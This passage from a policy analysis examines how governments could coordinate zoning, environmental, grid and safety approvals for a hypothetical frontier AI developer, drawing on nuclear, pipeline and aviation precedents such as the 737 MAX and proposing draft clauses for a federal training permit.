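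A company could also train several specialized models instead of one large one. Two runs of 9 × 10^25 operations together use nearly twice the threshold in the American laws, but neither run crosses it.

More overlap might close some of these gaps. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* argues that banks could shop for the weakest regulator because their regulators had separate authority, and that more overlap could have stopped them. Data centers are a fairly close parallel, since a company that dislikes one county can choose another. But if three laws all use the same threshold, a fourth law with that threshold won't catch anything they missed.

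### When an early approval makes later ones hard to refuse

Money the developer has already spent can also undermine reviewers' independence. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a group of companies start building the Fermi reactor near Detroit before it had decided whether the plant would be safe to run. Labor unions sued, arguing that once the plant existed, the commission would feel bound to license it.

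The Supreme Court ruled against the unions by 7 to 2 in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The majority said the builders had gone ahead at their own risk and that it couldn't assume the commission would break its promise to judge safety later. Justice Douglas thought this unrealistic, writing in dissent that "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" The commission licensed the reactor, and in October 1966 some of its fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the accident doesn't prove the commission had given in to pressure.

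Reviewers sometimes resist the pressure to approve. The Long Island Lighting Company spent about $6 billion on its Shoreham nuclear plant in New York. In 1983, Suffolk County concluded that the area could not be evacuated safely, and the state backed the county. The federal regulator granted a full operating license in April 1989, but by then the company had already agreed to give up the plant, which never went into commercial operation. The county had never approved the project's emergency plan, so it had no earlier decision of its own to defend.

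The hypothetical AI developer would create the same kind of pressure. At an assumed $25,000 each, the 140,000 chips for its site would cost $3.5 billion, more than a year's revenue. If an air permit came late, the state would have to choose between bending its rules and leaving the chips idle. Mississippi faced a similar choice when xAI's permanent turbines were late, and it let some of the temporary ones keep running.

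A safety reviewer would feel the most pressure to approve a model just before release, when the company has already paid to develop it and promised it to customers. Refusing before training would waste much less money. But an untrained model has no abilities to test, so the reviewer would have to judge the developer's plans.

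## How can separate approvals be coordinated?

Governments coordinate approvals in at least five ways, which differ mainly in whether any regulator gives up its power to refuse. A shared timetable makes agencies decide sooner, but each can still refuse. Delegation and mutual recognition can remove a review altogether because one regulator relies on another, but the regulator it relies on may miss something. A shared timetable would suit the hypothetical developer's siting approvals, and the developer could use most of the same evidence across its safety filings.

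| Design | Who decides | Who can refuse | What happens if regulators disagree | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency with a shared timetable | Each agency, on a common schedule | Every agency | The White House budget office can settle the dates but not the permits | FAST-41 |
| Delegation | A state, in place of the federal agency | The state | The federal agency can take its authority back | Agreement States |
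| Joint review | Each regulator, after shared technical work | Every regulator | Each follows its own law | US and Canadian reactor reviews |
| Mutual recognition | Mostly the home regulator | Both regulators | A joint board tries to settle it; either side can still ground an aircraft | US and EU aircraft certification |
| One license that requires proof of the others | The licensing agency | Every agency | One missing permit holds up the project | Federal pipeline certificates |

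### A lead agency and a shared timetable

Congress created a shared timetable for large infrastructure projects in 2015 through Title 41 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act (FAST-41). The U.S. Code's *Permitting process improvement* sets out the procedure.

1. By 15 February, the Permitting Council, a federal body that oversees the program, puts the project on a public online dashboard.
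2. By 8 March, a lead agency invites every other federal agency that may have a say. Each has 14 days to reply and takes part unless it opts out.
3. By 16 April, the lead agency issues a plan with a date for each federal decision and, as far as practicable, each state one.
4. If agencies can't agree on the dates, the council's executive director mediates. After 30 days the director of the White House budget office steps in, and has until day 60 to settle the dispute. No court can review the result.

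An agency that misses a date has to publish its reasons, propose a new date and report every month until it decides. Delays within governments' control can't extend the schedule by more than half unless the budget office agrees and explains the extension to Congress. But a missed date doesn't automatically give the company its permit. The savings clause in the U.S. Code rules out any presumption of approval and leaves the powers of federal, state and local agencies intact.

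Agencies also save work by sharing evidence. When a project needs a full environmental impact statement, the U.S. Code requires them to prepare a single joint statement unless the lead agency can justify more than one. Emily Domenech, executive director of the Federal Permitting Council, said in February 2026 that reviewing a power plant, its transmission line and a data center as one project took 25 percent less time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process* (2026).

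The first data center project to join the federal FAST permitting program, an expansion near Richmond, Virginia, did so in April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* (2026) reports that the council that runs the program claims its projects get a decision nearly 18 months sooner than comparable ones. Companies choose whether to join, so some of the difference may come from better-prepared applicants.

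The hypothetical developer might not qualify. Grist's *How Trump plans to fast-track mining in Montana* explains that a project must be subject to federal environmental review, and the company's site might not be if it is on private land. Even if the company qualified, the timetable would cover its state permits only if the state had joined.

In October 2026, Montana became the eleventh state to join the federal fast-track permitting program. According to KTVQ's *Montana joins federal fast-track permitting program*, opponents of a data center planned near Broadview feared that the federal government would help push it through. Governor Greg Gianforte replied that the state was not removing any requirements, and the state's environmental agency said it would keep to the deadlines in state law. The opponents still have some reason to worry, because volunteers have a harder time following several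 reviews at once than one at a time.

Congress has since gone beyond coordination with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a permitting law that President Trump signed in early December 2026. National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) explains that federal agencies in an environmental review generally get 90 days after its publication to decide on their own permits. The act also limits states' Section 401 certification to water quality and requires more evidence for a refusal.

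*BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*, from the environmental group NRDC, objects that the law weakens states' control over water and stops judges from halting projects that skipped a required review. Supporters could answer that some states had used water certification to block pipelines they opposed for reasons unrelated to water. Unlike a deadline for an agency's decision, these provisions change what the agency can decide.

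### Delegation: the Agreement States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors itself but has handed the licensing of most other radioactive materials, such as those hospitals use to treat cancer and construction firms use to check welds, to the states. Since 1959, the Atomic Energy Act has let a governor ask for the state to take over this role. If the NRC finds the state's program adequate to protect public health and compatible with its own, it gives up its authority over those materials in that state. A hospital there then needs a state license to use them instead of a federal one.

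Kentucky signed the first agreement in 1962, and about 40 states now have one. Teams that include staff from the NRC and other states review each state's program every few years. In 2013 the NRC put Georgia's program on probation. The NRC can also take back its authority, immediately in an emergency. A firm licensed in one state can generally do temporary work in another under that license after notifying the regulator there.

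Delegation works for these materials because thousands of users have similar equipment, and a state inspector can learn to judge whether a hospital is safe. Frontier training runs are more like reactors because there are few of them, an accident could hurt people in other states, and some of the relevant evidence is classified. Fifty state offices would struggle to judge whether a run was safe to start.

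Private verifiers could more easily check whether a developer was keeping its promises than judge whether those promises were good enough. Under *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), private verifiers could eventually help check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but only the federal government could decide whether the framework was adequate. The government would do all the checking at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of verifiers yet.

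### Joint review: one reactor, two regulators

In August 2019 the NRC and its Canadian counterpart agreed to cooperate on reviews of small and advanced reactors. Utilities in both countries were interested in the BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt design. Staff from the two regulators examined the same company documents on particular technical questions, such as how to analyze the strength of the reactor's steel-and-concrete structures. They then published joint reports on where their requirements led to the same answer and where they didn't.

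Canada licensed construction of a BWRX-300 reactor at Darlington, Ontario, in April 2025. A month later, the Tennessee Valley Authority applied to build the same design in Tennessee. Neither country's regulator had promised to accept the other's decision, so the Tennessee project still needed its own American permit.

A joint review saves a company from answering the same question twice, but it doesn't reduce the number of approvals. It suits countries whose rules differ too much for them to recognize each other's approvals. In a similar arrangement, the American and British safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release in December 2024, although neither could approve or block it.

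### Recognition, and what Europe relied on for the 737 MAX

An aircraft design needs a type certificate, which confirms that it meets safety rules. Under an agreement in force since May 2011, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does most of the review of Boeing's designs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines selected subjects, such as new technology, accepts the FAA's findings on the rest and issues its own certificate. The roles are reversed for Airbus's designs. Each agency also accepts many of the other's approvals of minor changes without a technical review.

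The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA did the same within three weeks. The plane's larger engines affected its handling, so Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to correct it. Two MAX aircraft crashed this way, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

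EASA had relied on the FAA, which had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing employees. During development Boeing had made MCAS about four times as strong, but not all of the reviewers knew. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, and that nobody had evaluated it as a complete system. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Both regulators had certified the plane, but both had depended on what Boeing disclosed about MCAS.

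After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. EASA then told the FAA that it would approve the repairs itself and review the design more broadly than the repairs required. The FAA cleared the plane in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021, and some of their conditions differed. For example, EASA let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023.

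The recognition agreement stayed in force, but EASA said it would examine American designs more closely. Congress tightened the FAA's control over manufacturers' employees who do work on the agency's behalf and required companies to disclose more about systems like MCAS.

The Boeing 737 MAX case supports limiting recognition but not abandoning it. EASA had kept the power to ground the plane without the FAA's agreement, and did so a day before the FAA acted. Its mistake was to accept the FAA's findings about a new safety-critical system that EASA hadn't examined properly. Recognition would be riskier for AI, because AI evaluators don't have similar standards or decades of accident records to compare, as the FAA and EASA did.

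### One license that checks for the others

A federal pipeline certificate usually requires the company to show that it has its other federal authorizations before starting construction. The Constitution Pipeline's certificate had this condition, but federal regulators let crews cut trees by hand in Pennsylvania while New York was still deciding.

The order of the steps matters because if a county and the federal licensing agency each waited for the other's approval, neither would ever decide. The pipeline regulator avoids this by issuing its certificate first and checking for the other permits later.

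*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would link several AI licenses in the United States. A developer would need a training license for a run above 10^25 operations, and a data center would need a compute license above 10^17 operations per second. A company building an application on a licensed model would need a third type of license, plus any approval its industry requires, such as one for a medical device. The compute threshold is so low that about 100 H100 chips would reach it at their rated speed, so the regulator would have to license many data centers too small to train a frontier model.

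One way to coordinate approvals is to merge them into a single permit. Germany's emissions permit for industrial plants includes the building permit and most other approvals, so the company gets one decision from one office. Water rights stay separate, and the town must often still consent. A large data center may need the emissions permit because of its backup generators.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

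None of these designs settles whether a country will accept a model trained abroad. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization to help with this. It would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own companies. The scheme would work in four steps.

1. The organization and national regulators agree on minimum standards, mainly for threats to public safety.
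2. The organization checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export chips to those countries.
4. A country has to adopt the trade bans to get certified itself.

The last step is meant to solve an old problem with treaties. Punishing a violator takes political effort, and every member would rather leave it to another. Here the bans would already be law, so members would need to make an effort to avoid enforcing them. The paper acknowledges that a large market could still leave and take others with it.

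The standards might require each country to issue separate licenses for a model trained with more than 10^24 operations, the company training it, and a data center with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The hypothetical developer's site would pass 10^24 operations in about five hours. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the 10^24 threshold as training methods improved.

Aviation is the closest precedent. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well countries oversee aviation. The FAA runs its own checks against the same standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country fails. In finance, an international body that sets rules against money laundering reports that 76 percent of countries complied in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether less money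 is being laundered. Still, the increase is some evidence that countries will change their laws to keep access to markets.

A serious objection to any international regulator is that its staff might pass a company's methods to a rival government. Under this proposal, they would rarely see those methods, since national officials would do the inspecting. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) places such monitoring of countries between self-reporting and direct inspection of data centers. The organization would still need some technical knowledge to set good standards, and leading countries might refuse to share it.

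Trade bans would also be harder to enforce on software than on aircraft, because a customs officer can't tell which AI model was used to design a car. The paper argues that the bans would be compatible with trade law, which allows measures for safety and national security as long as they aren't disguised protectionism. A country whose exports were banned would probably challenge that claim in a trade dispute.

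Another weakness of certifying regulators is that a competent one can still miss a dangerous product. An organization that certified aviation regulators in 2017 would almost certainly have certified the FAA, which approved the 737 MAX that year. A certificate for a whole country covers the regulator's laws, staff and record. Importing countries would therefore need to keep the right to test a model themselves, as they can now add requirements to the aviation standards. But if they tested every model, the developer would save little.

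Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the scheme start with a few major countries. A small group would agree sooner and share secrets more readily, but outsiders would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate.

### International limits on training

Some later proposals would give an international body more control over the training run itself. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that countries agree on computation limits that are legally binding in each country, so a license from one government couldn't authorize a run above those limits. Chips would report their use directly to an international agency, and large runs below the limits would have to meet shared standards.

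A country could refuse to join the agreement and train whatever it liked. To prevent this, the proposal relies on export controls on advanced chips, which few countries can make. The controls would work only while training depended on those chips and the countries that make them stayed in the agreement. The chips would also need reporting systems that their owners couldn't disable.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes a more gradual approach. An international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would harmonize standards and audit compliance, and countries might eventually let its auditors test data centers. Trager and colleagues had already objected that inspectors could spread secrets and that referring violations to the UN Security Council would be slow and political. The 2025 proposal accepts the first concern and recommends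 pilot projects to find inspection methods that don't leak secrets. Those pilots would be hard to run at a rival's data center before such methods existed, so the first ones would probably have to be among allies.

*Position* (2026) proposes leaving licensing to governments and standardizing the evidence. Each system would carry a machine-readable label that regulators in different countries could read, with comparable measurements such as its energy consumption and the origin of its data. The paper acknowledges that such standards can favor large companies, which can afford to comply with them and help write them. The proposed measurements cover bias, energy and data, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would need other measurements.

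No group of governments is known to have adopted any of these proposals.

### Which of the developer's approvals could be combined?

The hypothetical company with the 200-megawatt site needs approvals that protect different people. Neighbors want to be able to sleep, utility customers don't want to pay for the company's power lines, and everyone has an interest in whether the model is dangerous. Officials could coordinate these approvals without making one official responsible for weighing these interests against each other.

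| Approval or duty | Share a timetable? | Share evidence? | Merge the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Yes | Site plans and noise studies | No, neighbors' interests are local |
| Air and water permits | Yes | Site plans, fuel and water estimates | Only if one agency already handles both |
| Grid connection | Yes | Expected power use | No, it protects other customers |
| Export license, if some chips go abroad | Not necessary | Customer and security checks | No, it concerns foreign access |
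| State incident reports | Already short | One form for every recipient | Yes, into a single filing |
| State safety frameworks and the Illinois audit | Yes | One audit to the strictest standard | Possibly, under a federal law |
| Federal review before release | Yes, with foreign tests | Test results, unless classified | Among federal agencies, yes |
| EU notification and risk assessment | Partly | Test results and framework | No, unless the EU agrees to recognition |

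The siting approvals would benefit most from a lead agency. Mondaq's *Environmental Permitting For AI Data Centers* lists federal reviews that a large site may need for wastewater, wetlands, air pollution, endangered species and historic places, in addition to state and local reviews. The county would keep its vote, but one office could collect the site plans and fuel estimates, give them to every reviewer, and add up the conditions each reviewer wanted.

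Safety filings are easier to merge because they concern the same danger. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for common standards so that one audit could be used in several jurisdictions. It would also have Congress override state laws on frontier safety while leaving electricity and environmental policy to the states. ARI would let compliance with federal rules satisfy state rules that are equal or weaker, but states could still set stricter ones. Under either plan, a developer could get most of the savings from a common audit. The case for shared audits doesn't depend on the override, in which OpenAI has a commercial interest.

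A developer could give two safety evaluators the same documents and let them run different tests. Merging every review into one would remove the backup that a second reviewer provides.

### Clauses for a training permit

If Congress required a permit for training runs above 10^26 operations, the statute would need to coordinate the permit with related approvals. These clauses are one way to do that.

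> **Other laws.** This permit allows its holder to begin the training run it describes. It does not replace any approval for land, air, water or electricity, or any export license. No state may require a second permit for the same run to address catastrophic risk. States may require reports and audits that do not delay the run, and injured people may still sue.

This clause settles in advance questions that courts had to decide for reactors and dams. A state that distrusted the federal agency would reasonably object that it had lost its only way to stop a dangerous training run. A sponsor who shared that worry could delete the clause's third sentence.

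> **Shared evidence.** The applicant may submit one set of documents to every agency that needs them. The permit agency must consider tests and audits by qualified evaluators, including foreign ones. It must also run some tests itself and may examine anything. The permit holder must report within three days any change that could make an earlier finding wrong.

The last sentence is based on the 737 MAX, whose software was made more powerful while some reviewers were still working from an older description. Before a training run starts, the evidence would mostly be the developer's plan, its security, and tests of its earlier models. The agency would need to schedule further tests during the run, once there was a model to test.

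> **Secrecy.** Agencies may use shared documents only to carry out their legal duties and must limit access to staff who need them. Within 30 days of classifying a test result, an agency must either give the holder a summary that other regulators may read or state in writing that it cannot safely do so.

The developer whose classified test result the European Commission requested could use a written refusal to prove that it had at least asked. The limits on access follow the practice of the IAEA, which had staff sign nondisclosure agreements and let only a few people see intelligence so that governments would share it.

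> **Deadlines.** The agency must say within 15 days whether an application is complete and decide within 60 days after that. It may take another 30 days if it publishes its reasons. If it misses the final date, the application is not automatically approved, but the applicant may ask a court to order a decision within 14 days.

OpenAI prefers a different default for the federal pre-release evaluations it proposes. If the evaluator ran late, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from delays at an understaffed agency, and it makes some sense for an evaluation that can't block a release. The same default would be dangerous for a permit, because the agency would be most likely to run late on the most complicated applications. A developer could avoid most of the delay by applying while its data center was under construction.

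> **Revocation.** The agency may suspend a run at once if it has substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The suspension ends after 72 hours unless the agency asks a court to extend it. The agency may revoke the permit after a hearing if the holder broke its terms or new evidence shows that the run is unsafe. A change of administration is not grounds for revocation. Other agencies must report serious violations to the permit agency, but losing another approval does not by itself revoke this permit.

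The 72-hour limit comes from ARI's blueprint. It would have required Commerce to justify its June restrictions on Anthropic to a judge within three days. The rule about a change of administration resembles BAAJA's "project certainty" provisions. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) explains that these provisions limit the government's power to revoke permits that earlier administrations granted. But a training permit has to be easier to revoke on new evidence than a pipeline permit, because a model can acquire a dangerous ability halfway through a run, while a pipeline's risks change slowly.

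The final sentence prevents a dispute over turbine noise from becoming a federal AI offense. The county could still enforce its own rules, and if it shut off the turbines, the run would stop anyway. A developer can save a run's progress and resume later, so even a mistaken 72-hour suspension would waste computing time but wouldn't destroy the model.
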